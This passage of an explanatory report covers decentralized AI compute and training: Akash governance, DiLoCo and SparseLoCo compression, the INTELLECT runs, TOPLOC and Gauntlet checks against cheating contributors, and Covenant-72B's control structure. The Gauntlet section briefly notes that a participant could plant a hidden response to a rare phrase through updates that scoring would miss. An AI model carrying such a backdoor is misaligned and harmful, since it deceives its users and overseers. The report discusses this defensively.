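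Voting power is concentrated too, though no single validator has a majority. Akash had 90 validators in June 2026, according to the blockchain statistics site NodeStake. The largest held 11% of the stake, the top five held more than a third, and the top eight held half. Much of this stake belongs to other holders, who can cast their own votes; if they don't, their validator votes for them. Only 34% of all AKT was staked, so the top eight validators controlled the default vote of about 17% of all tokens. On this type of blockchain, validators with more than a third of the stake can halt the ledger by going offline. The top five could therefore stop new leases and payments together, though they could not switch off a provider's machine.

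Holders mostly vote on engineering budgets, token issuance and software upgrades. Their biggest recent decision was to abandon Akash's own blockchain. Osuri announced the plan in October 2025 and called Solana, a much larger blockchain, a "strong contender" to replace it, The Block reported. About a year later, 97% of the vote approved a 24-month move to Solana, according to Basis Desk's *Akash Network Approves 24-Month Migration to Solana* (2026). The result doesn't settle whether voters could have stopped Osuri, because hardly any of them opposed the move. They may have agreed with it, even though the tokens of the last two projects to make a similar move had lost more than 80% of their value, according to Daodu's *Akash Network Is Moving Its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain* (2026). After the move, Akash will depend on Solana's validators, which its own holders do not control, to process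 its transactions.

At io.net, one company can do much more on its own. Own Your Mind reports that io.net's servers schedule the jobs, verify the machines and run the hourly puzzles, and that suppliers must install a program whose code io.net does not publish. The company also changed its chief executive three times in two years without consulting anyone outside. Thousands of people may own the GPUs, but io.net decides which machines can run jobs and which owners get paid. Its fix for the fake-GPU episode depends on this power, because someone has to judge whether a machine passed verification.

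### One buyer, many owners

An Akash customer can divide a deployment into groups and rent each from a different provider. If a customer rents equal shares from twenty providers, each provider can refuse or end only its own lease. If one objects and closes its lease, the customer loses a twentieth of the machines and can post a new order to replace them.

Software can move a customer to another provider without human involvement. At a San Francisco hackathon in February 2026, one team built AkashGuard, an AI agent that checks a customer's services every 30 seconds. If it is more than 70% confident in its diagnosis of a failure, it closes the lease, accepts another provider's bid and waits for the replacement to start. The team built it to handle crashes, but a program like this could also replace an owner who deliberately cuts off a customer, because that can look just like a crash.

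Token holders could not easily stop the buyer either. They could vote for software that blocked a particular account, but the buyer could open another. They would also have trouble knowing whom to block, since the manifest goes directly to the provider.

Akash therefore offers a small alternative supply, without joint consent. If all 334 GPUs on Akash had been H100s, they could have run twenty copies of DeepSeek-R1, at sixteen GPUs per copy. That might be plenty for a university or a small company that had lost its usual supplier, but the customers of a large AI company could not all move there.

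## Prime Intellect's INTELLECT models and the bandwidth problem

Akash's machines can run a finished model, but scattered machines are much worse at training one. Prime Intellect, a San Francisco start-up, set out to change that. Its founders, Johannes Hagemann and Vincent Weisser, raised $5.5 million in April 2024 for a platform that would pool spare computing power from around the world to build open models, according to Rowe (2024) in Fortune. Later that year the company trained INTELLECT-1 on machines across three continents, but in 2025 it trained INTELLECT-3 in a single cluster.

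### Why training machines sit side by side

Training adjusts a model's weights, or parameters, a little at a time. The standard way to share this work is to give each machine a copy of the model and a different part of each batch of text. Each machine calculates a gradient, a list with one number per parameter giving the direction and size of the change that would improve the model's predictions. The machines average their gradients and all make the same change before any of them starts the next batch.

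Inside a data center the averaging is fast. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, put the best data center links at 3.2 terabits a second, while the connections between their own scattered machines ran at 0.5 to 4 gigabits. Home connections are slower still. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works through an example with an upload speed of 60 megabits a second, which is typical for a household. If the machines can spend ten minutes on each exchange, a connection can carry

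60 million bits × 600 seconds = 36 billion bits.

Half of that goes to sending and half to receiving. At 32 bits per number, 18 billion bits is enough for a model with about 560 million parameters (Epoch AI rounds this to 600 million), which is very small by current standards.

For DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, a single exchange would take

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits a second ≈ 8 days.

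DeepSeek's training run needed about 235,000 updates, so over home connections the machines would spend around 5,000 years just communicating.

### DiLoCo

Most attempts to get around this start from a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each worker train alone for hundreds of steps before it talks to the others. A worker here is a group of chips in one place with a complete copy of the model. With *k* workers, round *t* goes like this:

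1. Every worker starts from the same shared parameters, θ(*t*−1).
2. Each worker *i* makes *H* inner updates on its own share of the data, using AdamW, a standard training algorithm. It ends with its own parameters, θᵢ(*t*).
3. Each worker calculates how far it has moved, Δᵢ = θ(*t*−1) − θᵢ(*t*). This difference is its pseudo-gradient.
4. The workers average their pseudo-gradients: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δₖ) ÷ *k*.
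5. An outer update applies Δ to the shared parameters, which gives θ(*t*), and every worker takes a fresh copy.

Suppose four members of Dana's club try this, and one parameter starts the round at 1.00. After each member trains alone for 500 steps, the parameter's values in the four copies are 0.90, 0.94, 0.88 and 0.92. The pseudo-gradients are 0.10, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.08, which average 0.09. The simplest outer update would subtract 0.09 to give 0.91, the average of the four copies. That worked poorly in DeepMind's tests, so DiLoCo uses Nesterov momentum, which also carries forward part of the movement from earlier rounds. A parameter that keeps moving in the same direction therefore moves further.

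DeepMind's main experiment trained a model of 150 million parameters on eight workers, each taking 500 steps between exchanges. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Ordinary training with the same data and computing power reached 15.30 and required 500 times as much communication. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 made perplexity only 2.9% worse.

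Exchanging once every 500 updates would cut the 5,000 years in Epoch AI's example to about ten.

### Making each exchange smaller

Quantization stores each number in fewer bits, and INTELLECT-1 used 8 bits instead of 32. The software takes a range of six standard deviations on either side of the average, divides it into 256 equal buckets, and, for each value, sends only the number of its bucket. The receiving machine looks up a typical value for that bucket and adds the values at full precision to keep rounding errors from building up. Jaghouar and colleagues argue that rounding pseudo-gradients is safer than rounding the weights, because an error then affects only the latest change.

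Sparsification leaves most of the numbers out. If a machine has changes of 9, −6, 2 and 1 for four parameters but may send only two, it sends the 9 and the −6. Discarding the others would lose information permanently, so most methods add error feedback, in which the machine saves what it did not send and adds it to its next changes. If those are 1, 1, 2 and 1, the totals are 1, 1, 4 and 2, and it sends the 4 and the 2. SparseLoCo, the method behind the later Covenant-72B run, combines sparsification with quantization and DiLoCo.

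Using 4-bit numbers would cut the ten years to about fifteen months. Sending only a quarter of those numbers would reduce that to roughly four months, ignoring the extra data needed to identify them. But a household would still need a machine able to hold all 671 billion parameters, which take up 2.7 terabytes at full precision. DiLoCo doesn't remove this requirement. Pluralis, another start-up, avoids it by splitting the model across machines.

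Machines can also keep training while they exchange parameters. Streaming DiLoCo, a later version of the method, does this by sending one portion of the parameters at a time. Epoch AI estimates that this would have let Prime Intellect train a model about twice the size of INTELLECT-1 over the same connections. The gain is limited because a bigger model needs a bigger cluster, which finishes the steps between exchanges faster and leaves less time to send the parameters.

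All this has a price. Drawing on *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Epoch AI calculates that going from one DiLoCo worker to eight is like losing a factor of about 1.5 in computing power. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, 10,000 workers would lose a factor of

1.5^(log₈ 10,000) ≈ 1.5^4.4 ≈ 6.

A network of 10,000 workers would need about six times the computing of a centralized run to produce an equally good model, according to an extrapolation that Epoch AI calls naive. The range it starts from is tiny compared with the range it covers. DeepMind's original DiLoCo experiment shows some of this loss of efficiency. One worker that made all eight workers' updates in sequence reached a perplexity of 14.72, better than DiLoCo's 15.02, but it took eight times as long.

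Epoch AI is nonetheless optimistic that bandwidth will not be the main limit on distributed training. Developers have not yet tested many of these techniques at scale or together, so Epoch expects some to fail, but it thinks there are enough that others will work.

### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens of text between October 10 and November 22, 2024. The run began with four nodes and grew to fourteen, spread over as many as eight data centers in North America, Europe and Asia. Each node was a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, so the run used 112 chips at its largest.

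The company chose a cautious 100 inner steps per round, which took about 38 minutes. The median exchange took 103 seconds when every node was in the United States and 469 seconds (just under eight minutes) when the nodes spanned three continents. Even across three continents, the chips were computing 83% of the time. The run sent 400 times less data than it would have with an exchange at every step, because DiLoCo cut the data by a factor of 100 and quantization cut it by another factor of 4.

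The nodes passed their updates around a ring, so one slow link slowed all of them, and good links sometimes became slow for no apparent reason. The software kept measuring the connections and rearranging the ring to make its slowest link as fast as possible. It also dropped any node that had sent no signal for six seconds. A new node had to download the current model from another one, and the rest stopped for the 30 to 60 minutes this took. Training continued smoothly when nodes left one at a time, but when four of the twelve disappeared together, Prime Intellect restarted from a saved copy.

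INTELLECT-1 was a weak model. Its base version scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing gets 25%. Meta's LLaMA-7B, a smaller model from early 2023 trained on the same amount of text, scored 35.1%, and LLaMA-13B scored 46.9%. Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 about level with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model trained with a similar amount of computing. If that is right, INTELLECT-1 was weak mainly because the training run was small, not because the machines were far apart. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) compares it with Meta's Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens using 16,000 H100s. That is about 40 times INTELLECT-1's parameters and 15 times its training text, or 600 times the computing.

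Thirty sponsors supplied the nodes for INTELLECT-1, including the AI companies Hugging Face and Arcee AI and individuals who went by their social media names. All of them connected through one private network. The Decoder reported at the time that Prime Intellect was still building a system that would let anyone contribute securely. In practice, therefore, only approved contributors could take part in INTELLECT-1.

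### How INTELLECT-2 checked strangers' work

Prime Intellect opened its next run, INTELLECT-2, to outside contributors in spring 2025 by changing the work they did. The run used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, a program marks the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Contributors' computers can run these attempts without communicating with each other, because they only need to download the latest weights and upload their answers. In its launch post, *INTELLECT-2*, Prime Intellect promised that anyone could contribute computing power without permission.

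Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained *INTELLECT-2* from QwQ-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, using 285,000 mathematics and programming problems. At each step, outside workers generated sixteen answers to each of 256 problems. A trusted cluster then compared the answers to each problem and updated the weights. If all sixteen were right or all sixteen were wrong, the comparison provided nothing to learn from, so the software discarded the group and requested more. This wasted many answers, but the outside workers could supply plenty, since they did about four and a half times as much computing as the training cluster.

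Sending out 62 gigabytes of new weights took 14 minutes on average. To avoid waiting, the workers generated answers with weights two steps old. In an earlier test on a smaller model, weights up to four steps old had not hurt training. Contributors still needed a fast connection, because at 60 megabits a second the download would take more than two hours, while the cluster finished a step about every 22 minutes.

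Prime Intellect also had to guard against workers who might save money by running a smaller or more heavily compressed model than the one they were sent, a form of cheating that io.net's hourly puzzle cannot detect. To catch this, it used a method called TOPLOC. While the worker generates an answer, the software takes a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations every 32 tokens, which slows the work by about 1%. A validator later runs the finished answer through the correct model and compares fingerprints, allowing for small differences between chips. This check is up to 100 times faster than generating the answer, because the model can process all the tokens at once.

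A worker could cheat more cleverly by writing the answer with a small model and using the large one only to produce the fingerprints. Validators therefore looked for answers containing many words to which the large model assigned very low probabilities. Workers could also save compute by stopping an answer early, so validators checked that each answer either reached the maximum length or ended where the model gave ending at least a 10% probability. Workers could not pick easy problems either, because their network address, the step number and the number of files they had already submitted determined which problems they got, and a validator could repeat the calculation.

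The validators checked a random sample of files, usually within a minute. If a file failed, the worker was penalized and removed from the pool. Workers did not know which files the validators would check, so cheating on any file was risky. This is an advance over merely proving that a chip exists, but it works because the validators have the right model and everyone trusts them, and that trust came from Prime Intellect's own setup.

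The training system was more successful than the model it produced. INTELLECT-2 scored 78.8% on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 76.6% for QwQ-32B, and 67.8% on a programming test, compared with 66.1%. It was slightly worse than QwQ-32B at following instructions. Alibaba had already trained QwQ-32B extensively with reinforcement learning, which left little room for improvement.

It is also hard to tell how many people took part. Epoch AI counts more than 800 nodes. Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledge eighteen contributors, and at least one name, @jackminong, matches an author's. The list may be incomplete, but one person can run many nodes, just as one person can hold many blockchain accounts.

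### Back to one cluster

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 on 512 Nvidia H200 chips in one cluster over two months. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active at a time. Prime Intellect started from GLM-4.5-Air, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and trained it on supervised examples and then with reinforcement learning. INTELLECT-3 scored 90.8% on the mathematics competition where INTELLECT-2 had scored 78.8%. This does not show that centralized training is better, because INTELLECT-3 also had a different starting model, more parameters and different training tasks.

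Prime Intellect's release post, *INTELLECT-3*, gives no reason for leaving distributed training, but the technical details suggest a few. If INTELLECT-3's weights are stored in the same way as INTELLECT-2's, sending them out at the same speed would take about 45 minutes, compared with 14 for INTELLECT-2. Before each run, the engineers checked that the cluster's network could carry at least 160 gigabytes a second, about 300 times the speed of the fastest link in INTELLECT-1. One version of the training algorithm still congested the network.

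The tasks had changed too. INTELLECT-2's workers ran the model's code on their own machines, and Jaghouar and colleagues considered the isolation good enough only for simple programming puzzles. INTELLECT-3 also learned to fix bugs in real software projects by running commands and editing files. For its programming puzzles alone, Prime Intellect ran more than 4,000 sealed-off environments at once. Doing this safely on strangers' computers would have been much harder.

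Outsiders could still contribute to INTELLECT-3, but with problems for the model to solve instead of chips. Prime Intellect drew on its public hub, where anyone can publish training tasks. Epoch AI thinks the run's success could lead to larger distributed runs, since INTELLECT-3's software still generates answers separately from updating the weights.

By 2026 the company's main business was selling tools and computing power. In July it raised $130 million at a valuation of $1 billion from investors that included the venture arms of Nvidia, Intel and Dell. SiliconANGLE's *Prime Intellect raises $130M at $1B valuation for its AI training platform* (2026) describes a cloud platform for customizing open models. The company had more than 6,000 customers and over $100 million in annualized revenue, according to Silicon Valley Daily's *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect* (2026). In August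 it launched a coding agent, which had 300,000 downloads by October (Thomas, Müller and Karten, *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust*, 2026). That month it also bought Moondream, a start-up with technology for running models faster (Bishop, *Prime Intellect acquires Moondream, a vision AI startup founded in Seattle*, 2026). Palazzolo's *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference* calls the company a "neocloud", the industry's word for a newer cloud company that specializes in AI.

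Weisser still argues that open weights mean little if a handful of companies control the infrastructure for improving them, according to AI Engineer's conference profile *Vincent Weisser*. A new cloud company adds another supplier, but each of its customers still depends on one company, much as Amazon's customers do.

### Nous Research and Consilience 40B

The start-up Nous Research, which advertised a 10,000-fold or greater cut in communication with DisTrO, has moved in a similar direction. Its published method, DeMo, had more modest results in tests. *DeMo* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) has the machines communicate at every step, as in ordinary training, but send very little each time.

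Each machine keeps its own momentum, a running total of recent gradients in which older ones gradually fade. It splits the momentum into blocks of 64 by 64 numbers and applies the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses to compress photographs. The transform rewrites each block as a mix of simple wave patterns, a few of which usually contain most of the information. The machine sends only the largest few of each block's 4,096 values and subtracts what it sent from its momentum. The rest stays in the momentum and can build up until it is large enough to send, which provides error feedback without using extra memory.

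In tests on 64 H100s, a model of about 300 million parameters performed as well as it did with ordinary training, while each chip sent 7.5 megabytes per step instead of 637, about 85 times less. With a billion-parameter model, each chip sent 55 megabytes instead of 2,417. At 60 megabits a second, that takes about seven seconds instead of more than five minutes. The most extreme setting sent about 700 times less data than ordinary training, but scored slightly lower on some tests. These figures cover only what each chip sends. Each chip must also receive every other chip's selection, so the amount it receives grows with the number of chips in the network.

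Nous Research trains models on its Psyche network, where smart contracts on the Solana blockchain coordinate the machines. The network's first big run trained Consilience 40B, a model with 40 billion parameters. Nous's *The Next Phase of Psyche* calls this the largest distributed pretraining run ever, in both parameters and data. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from general text.) The post gives no benchmark scores and presents the run mainly as proof that the method works, saying that Nous was now "moving from provability to performance".

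Nous's new plan was to train several models in parallel, including small experiments to find the best mix of data for later ones. It also planned to train a version of Hermes 4, its own line of models, on top of a 36-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company ByteDance. Nous praised that model's reasoning and tool use, and evidently did not think Consilience 40B was a better starting point.

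INTELLECT-2 and INTELLECT-3 also began with models from Chinese companies. In all three cases, Prime Intellect depended on a single firm that had already pretrained the model and chosen to publish its weights.

### Who was in charge

| Run | Who approved participants | Who chose the data | Who held the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect, in practice | Prime Intellect | Every node, then the public |
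| INTELLECT-2 | Software tested the hardware, and Prime Intellect's server sent invitations | Prime Intellect | The training cluster and every worker, then the public |
| INTELLECT-3 | Nobody outside supplied machines | Prime Intellect, partly from its public hub | Prime Intellect, then the public |
| Psyche runs | Nous's post does not say | Nous | Every machine, if training used DeMo as published |

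Nous says the Psyche contracts coordinate training with "no human intermediary". That may be true of the network's daily operation, but people at Nous still decided which models to train and what to train them on. A smart contract can also enforce a list of approved participants that one company wrote.

INTELLECT-2 came closest to being permissionless. Its contributors did about four-fifths of the computing but had no say in what the model learned. Prime Intellect chose the problems, ran the training cluster, and could block any worker. Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledge that the server handing out the work was a possible single point of failure, and say they planned to replace it with a system in which the machines would find each other. Contributors could leave, but many would have had to leave together to stop the run. None of Prime Intellect's training runs needed several independent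 parties to agree.

Each contributor's node held a full copy of INTELLECT-1 throughout training, so if Prime Intellect had abandoned the run halfway, any contributor could have continued it alone. With eight H100s, the second half would have taken about four months.

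## Covenant-72B: a model trained by anonymous participants

Prime Intellect decided who could contribute machines to INTELLECT-1, but Covenant AI trained a model seven times as large with participants it did not need to identify. The project ran on Bittensor's Subnet 3, also known as Templar, where anyone could register and the network paid participants in tokens for useful work. Training began on September 12, 2025, according to Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) described the finished model the following March. The model has 72.7 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. The amount of text is an estimate because participants sent in only their updates, so Covenant AI could not see exactly how much each had processed.

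### SparseLoCo

Every participant held a complete copy of the model and trained it alone for 30 steps, which took about 20 minutes. Then they exchanged updates using SparseLoCo, a variant of DiLoCo in which each machine sends only a small part of its pseudo-gradient. With *R* participants, round *t* goes like this:

1. Participant *i* trains its copy and calculates its pseudo-gradient, Δᵢ, exactly as in DiLoCo.
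2. It adds what it left unsent in earlier rounds, eᵢ(*t*−1), after shrinking it by 5%: aᵢ = 0.95 × eᵢ(*t*−1) + Δᵢ.
3. It picks out the largest values in aᵢ and rounds them. The result is its message, mᵢ = Q(Top-k(aᵢ)), where Top-k is the picking and Q the rounding.
4. It saves the rest for later: eᵢ(*t*) = aᵢ − mᵢ.
5. Everyone averages the messages and makes the same change to the shared parameters: θ(*t*) = θ(*t*−1) − α × (m₁ + … + m_R) ÷ *R*. The step size α was 1 for the first part of the run.

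Suppose one parameter's pseudo-gradient is 0.02 in every round, which is too small to send. The unsent amount grows to 0.039 after two rounds and 0.057 after three, and could eventually approach 0.40, or twenty rounds' worth. At some point it becomes large enough to send. This accumulation has much the same effect as DiLoCo's momentum.

SparseLoCo drops the momentum for this reason. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on models with 512 million parameters in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*. DiLoCo's loss, the average error in predicting text, was 2.760 with momentum and 2.868 without it. They then gave each machine its own momentum and deleted the largest entries after every exchange, much as SparseLoCo does with the values it has sent. The loss was 2.761, so the deletions did almost no harm.

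To choose what to send, the software divides the model into blocks of 4,096 values and takes the 64 largest from each. Each value gets 2 bits, enough for four possible levels, and another 12 bits give its position in the block, since 2¹² = 4,096. Compared with sending every value at 32 bits, the saving is

(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × (2 + 12)) = 131,072 ÷ 896 ≈ 146.

In theory, a more efficient code could store each position in about 7.4 bits, but Lidin and colleagues found that it added too much overhead. For the whole model, each update shrank from 291 gigabytes to about 2 gigabytes. The machines also exchanged updates only once every 30 steps, so in total they sent about 4,400 times less data than if they had sent full 32-bit updates at every step. The equivalent reduction for INTELLECT-1 was 400 times.

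This much compression may have made the model slightly worse. In tests with 512-million-parameter models, ordinary training reached a loss of 2.69. SparseLoCo reached 2.70 when it sent 3.12% of the values, but 2.79 when it sent 0.78%, which was worse than DiLoCo. Covenant sent 1.56%. The largest model in the SparseLoCo tests had 2 billion parameters. Covenant had no 72-billion-parameter model trained on the same data in a data center to compare with.

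Each exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the chips were computing for

20 minutes ÷ (20 minutes + 70 seconds) = 1,200 ÷ 1,270 ≈ 94.5% of the time.

INTELLECT-1's chips were computing 83% of the time across three continents, with a much smaller model. The 70-second exchange time doesn't fit the connection speeds Lidin and colleagues give, which are at most 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. At those speeds, uploading 2 gigabytes would take almost two and a half minutes, and downloading the updates of 19 other participants would take another ten. The chips would be computing only about 60% of the time. If the speeds were in megabytes, which are eight times larger, the exchange would take about a minute and a half. The participants probably had much faster connections than an ordinary household.

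### How Gauntlet chose whose work counted

Strangers who earn tokens for updates have a reason to send junk. To deal with this, Covenant used Gauntlet, a scoring system that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, had tested on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. A validator measures the shared model's loss on a small sample of text, applies a scaled-down version of one participant's update, and measures the loss again:

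LossScore = L(θ) − L(θ − *c*Δ)

Here L is the loss, Δ is the update and *c* is a small step size. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.496, the score is 0.004. If the update makes the model worse, the score is negative.

These scores vary between rounds, even for a participant who does the same thing every time, and the validator has time to test only a few participants per round (five in the earlier run). It therefore uses the scores only to rank the participants it has just tested. OpenSkill, a rating system designed for multiplayer games, combines these rankings over time. If Ana ranks above Ben in one round and Ben ranks above Carla in another, Ana's rating can rise above Carla's even though the two were never tested in the same round.

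A lazy participant could also download someone else's update, which everyone can read, and submit it as their own. To catch this, Gauntlet assigns each participant a portion of the training data. The validator checks whether an update helps more on that portion than on randomly chosen text, and records +1 if it does and −1 if it does not. For example, Ana trained on her portion, so her update might cut the loss by 0.006 there and by 0.004 on other text. If Ben copies it, the update should help about as much on his portion as on other text, so his results average near zero. The final score is this average multiplied by the rating, so Ben earns almost nothing even though the update he copied was good. The same test catches an owner who sends one update under several identities.

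The validator also runs quick checks on many more participants. It checks whether an update arrived on time and in the right format, and compares a few of the participant's parameters with its own to see whether the two copies still match. In the earlier run, each failure multiplied the average by 0.75, so four in a row cut it to less than a third.

The software then averaged the updates from the highest scorers, up to 20 per round, into the model. Before averaging, it adjusted the size of each update relative to the median so that nobody could dominate by sending huge numbers. Learn Bittensor's *τemplar* describes an earlier attack, on Christmas Day, in which someone disrupted the whole subnet with oversized updates and kept the developers up for 48 hours.

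Prime Intellect's TOPLOC checked that a worker had run the right model, whereas Gauntlet checks only whether the result helps. Participants were therefore free to find faster ways to train, and when they did, Covenant shortened the time it gave them. But an update that improves predictions on ordinary text can still be harmful. For example, a participant might teach the model a hidden response to a rare phrase. In the earlier paper, Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that Gauntlet remains vulnerable to undetected malicious behavior.

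### Better than earlier distributed models, and level with 2023

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two models trained over the internet and two trained in conventional clusters. The conventionally trained models were Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and K2, a 65-billion-parameter open model from the research group LLM360. The figures are the percentages of questions each model answered correctly with no worked examples in the prompt.

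| Test | Covenant-72B | LLaMA-2-70B | K2 | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience 40B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 56.8 | 57.4 | 53.8 | 44.8 | 31.1 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 80.9 | 79.6 | 76.0 | 71.8 | 55.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.6 | 82.6 | 82.5 | 77.4 | 76.1 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.0 | 49.4 | 48.0 | 43.8 | 35.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 80.6 | 84.3 | 82.9 | 70.3 | 63.7 |
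| WinoGrande (working out pronouns) | 75.9 | 80.4 | 76.4 | 63.3 | 57.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 67.1 | 65.6 | 65.5 | 32.7 | 24.2 |

Covenant-72B beat both of the other internet-trained models on all seven tests. It lost to LLaMA-2-70B on five of them and to K2 on four, but it did well for the computing it used. Measured roughly, as parameters times tokens, that was about 12% less than K2 used and a little over half as much as LLaMA-2-70B used.

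Covenant-72B's lead on MMLU appeared in the last 90 of 6,190 training rounds, when Covenant switched from web text to a mix that included instructions, code and mathematics. The model's MMLU score rose from 62.5 to 67.1, while its scores on several of the easier tests fell slightly. Before the switch, it was behind both LLaMA-2-70B and K2 on MMLU, so the lead probably comes more from the choice of data than from the way the machines worked together.

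Consilience did surprisingly badly. Its MMLU score was no better than guessing, and INTELLECT-1 beat it on all seven tests despite being trained with about a fifth as much compute. Lidin and colleagues tested a saved copy from Consilience's first run. If that copy is representative, its poor results help explain why Nous wanted to build its next model on someone else's.

Covenant then trained its model further on conversations to turn it into a chatbot. The network's participants took no part in this stage. The chatbot scored 64.7% at following instructions, compared with 40.7% for LLaMA-2's chat version and 45.5% for K2's. It also beat both on a set of competition mathematics problems. On grade-school word problems it scored 63.9%, well behind K2's 79.0%, and it did worse than both models on two tests of reasoning.

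The conventional models are old. Meta released LLaMA-2 in 2023. Two later models of about the same size, LLaMA-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, score about 80 and 85 on MMLU, according to Own Your Mind's *Templar's Exit*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *ImportAI 449*, an issue of his AI newsletter, that people would have been pleased to use Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but that it was a bit old-fashioned for 2026. He thought it showed that distributed training could produce models with "vague utility", and noted that it used about 160 chips while frontier models use tens or hundreds of thousands. He still considered the technique worth watching, and could imagine models like this running on people's own devices.

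### Who could have acted alone

Anyone could register, but few people could afford to compete. Covenant told participants to bring at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which Own Your Mind prices at $30,000 to $40,000 each, or $240,000 to $320,000 for eight. Covenant-72B's participants were therefore more likely to be small companies, or people renting from a cloud provider, than owners of home computers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had compared Bittensor's approach to Folding@home, which runs on volunteers' home computers. If several participants rented from the same provider, that provider could have shut off all their machines.

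No single participant could have stopped the run by leaving. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates each round and Gauntlet accepted 16.9, so others were usually ready to take a vacant place. Having these spare participants meant that about three in ten submissions went unused. The 94.5% figure doesn't include this waste. Assuming everyone who submitted an update trained for the full 20 minutes, only about 65% of their machines' time went into the model.

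The validator had much more power. In the earlier run, the validator with the most stake supplied the list of accepted participants and the saved copies of the model that newcomers needed to join. The developers chose this arrangement for simplicity and said they could decentralize it later. In the 72-billion-parameter run, the largest validator also kept the saved copies, according to Covenant's progress report. Participants had to follow the validator's list, because anyone who averaged a different set of updates would get a different model and fail the matching check. When the validator ran out of memory and crashed, some participants fell out of step.

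Covenant probably ran this validator itself. Its progress report does not name the operator, but it describes the crashes as problems its own team had worked to fix. taostats' *Subnet Metagraph*, recorded later, lists three active validators on Subnet 3, one with about 92% of the stake weight. That validator's key was also receiving the miners' entire share of the rewards. Around that time the subnet was destroying 95% to 100% of miners' rewards, according to The TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?*. A Bittensor subnet can do this by assigning the rewards to its owner's key, so the dominant validator was probably run by the subnet's owner, which was Covenant until April 2026. However, the record comes from after training ended, and stake may have been more evenly spread during the run.

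Whoever held that key could cut off pay to everyone, including people who had spent $300,000 on chips for the run. Miners were already under financial pressure. The TAO Daily's *Covenant AI’s TGIF Recap* reports the team's view that token prices and the cost of B200s had left miners little room to optimize, and that their performance had stopped improving.

All updates passed through Cloudflare's storage service. Each participant opened a storage account there and published its access details so that the validator and the other participants could read its updates. This avoided having to connect strangers' machines directly and gave every upload a reliable time stamp. However, Cloudflare could have halted the run by closing the accounts. Any halt would probably have been temporary, because other companies offer compatible storage and every participant had a copy of the model.

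Covenant chose the model's design, the training data and the schedule, and it changed the schedule during the run. When fewer participants joined than it had planned for, it lengthened the run by holding the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each step, steady for 13,500 steps. When progress later stalled, it reduced α from 1 to 0.65. Engineers in any training lab make decisions like these. The participants had no vote on them. They could change their own training code, but they were paid only if their updates helped Covenant's model.

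### Were there really 70 participants?

Lidin and colleagues report that at least 70 unique participants contributed. They counted UIDs, the numbered places that Bittensor gives to registered miners and validators. They call the total a lower bound because a UID can change owners, so one UID may have represented more than one participant.

The count could also be too high. According to Bittensor's documentation, each UID on a subnet must have its own hotkey, a kind of account key, but one person can create many hotkeys. If one company held ten of the 70 UIDs and everyone else held one, there were 61 participants. The count is a lower bound only if no owner had more than one UID, and there is no way to check that on an open network.

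Gauntlet discourages participants from running extra identities but doesn't prevent it. An owner can't send the same update twice, and in the earlier version pay rose with the square of the score, so doubling one identity's score paid more than running two ordinary ones. But someone with sixteen B200s could still run two identities that each did real work on separate data. Both would improve the model, so there were no grounds for rejecting them. At the prices in Own Your Mind, the 160 chips needed to fill all twenty places would cost about $5 million to $6 million. A medium-sized company could have afforded that, though nothing suggests that one owner filled every place.

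Later accounts dropped this uncertainty. The TAO Daily's *Templar’s Covenant-72B Becomes the Largest Decentralized LLM Training Run Ever Completed* describes the identities as "70+ independent peers". Covenant AI claims "20+ independent contributors" on the model's download page, *Covenant-72B*, which is more cautious but still assumes that the owners were separate. Independence matters more than the total in judging whether one party could control the training. If one owner held eleven of the twenty accepted places in a round, that owner supplied most of that round's update, however many others took part in the run.

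### What open release does to joint consent

Covenant published the weights under the Apache 2.0 license, which is irrevocable and lets anyone run, change or sell the model. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights take about 145 gigabytes, so they barely fit in the memory of two H100 chips. Dana could rent two H100s on Akash and run the model without permission from Covenant, the validator, the other participants or Bittensor's token holders.

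Covenant AI had posted partly trained versions of the model on its *Covenant72B* page during training, including one after 420 billion tokens. In April 2026, Covenant left Bittensor, the network that trained the model, calling it "decentralization theatre", as The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reports. Neither side could then take the weights away from anyone.

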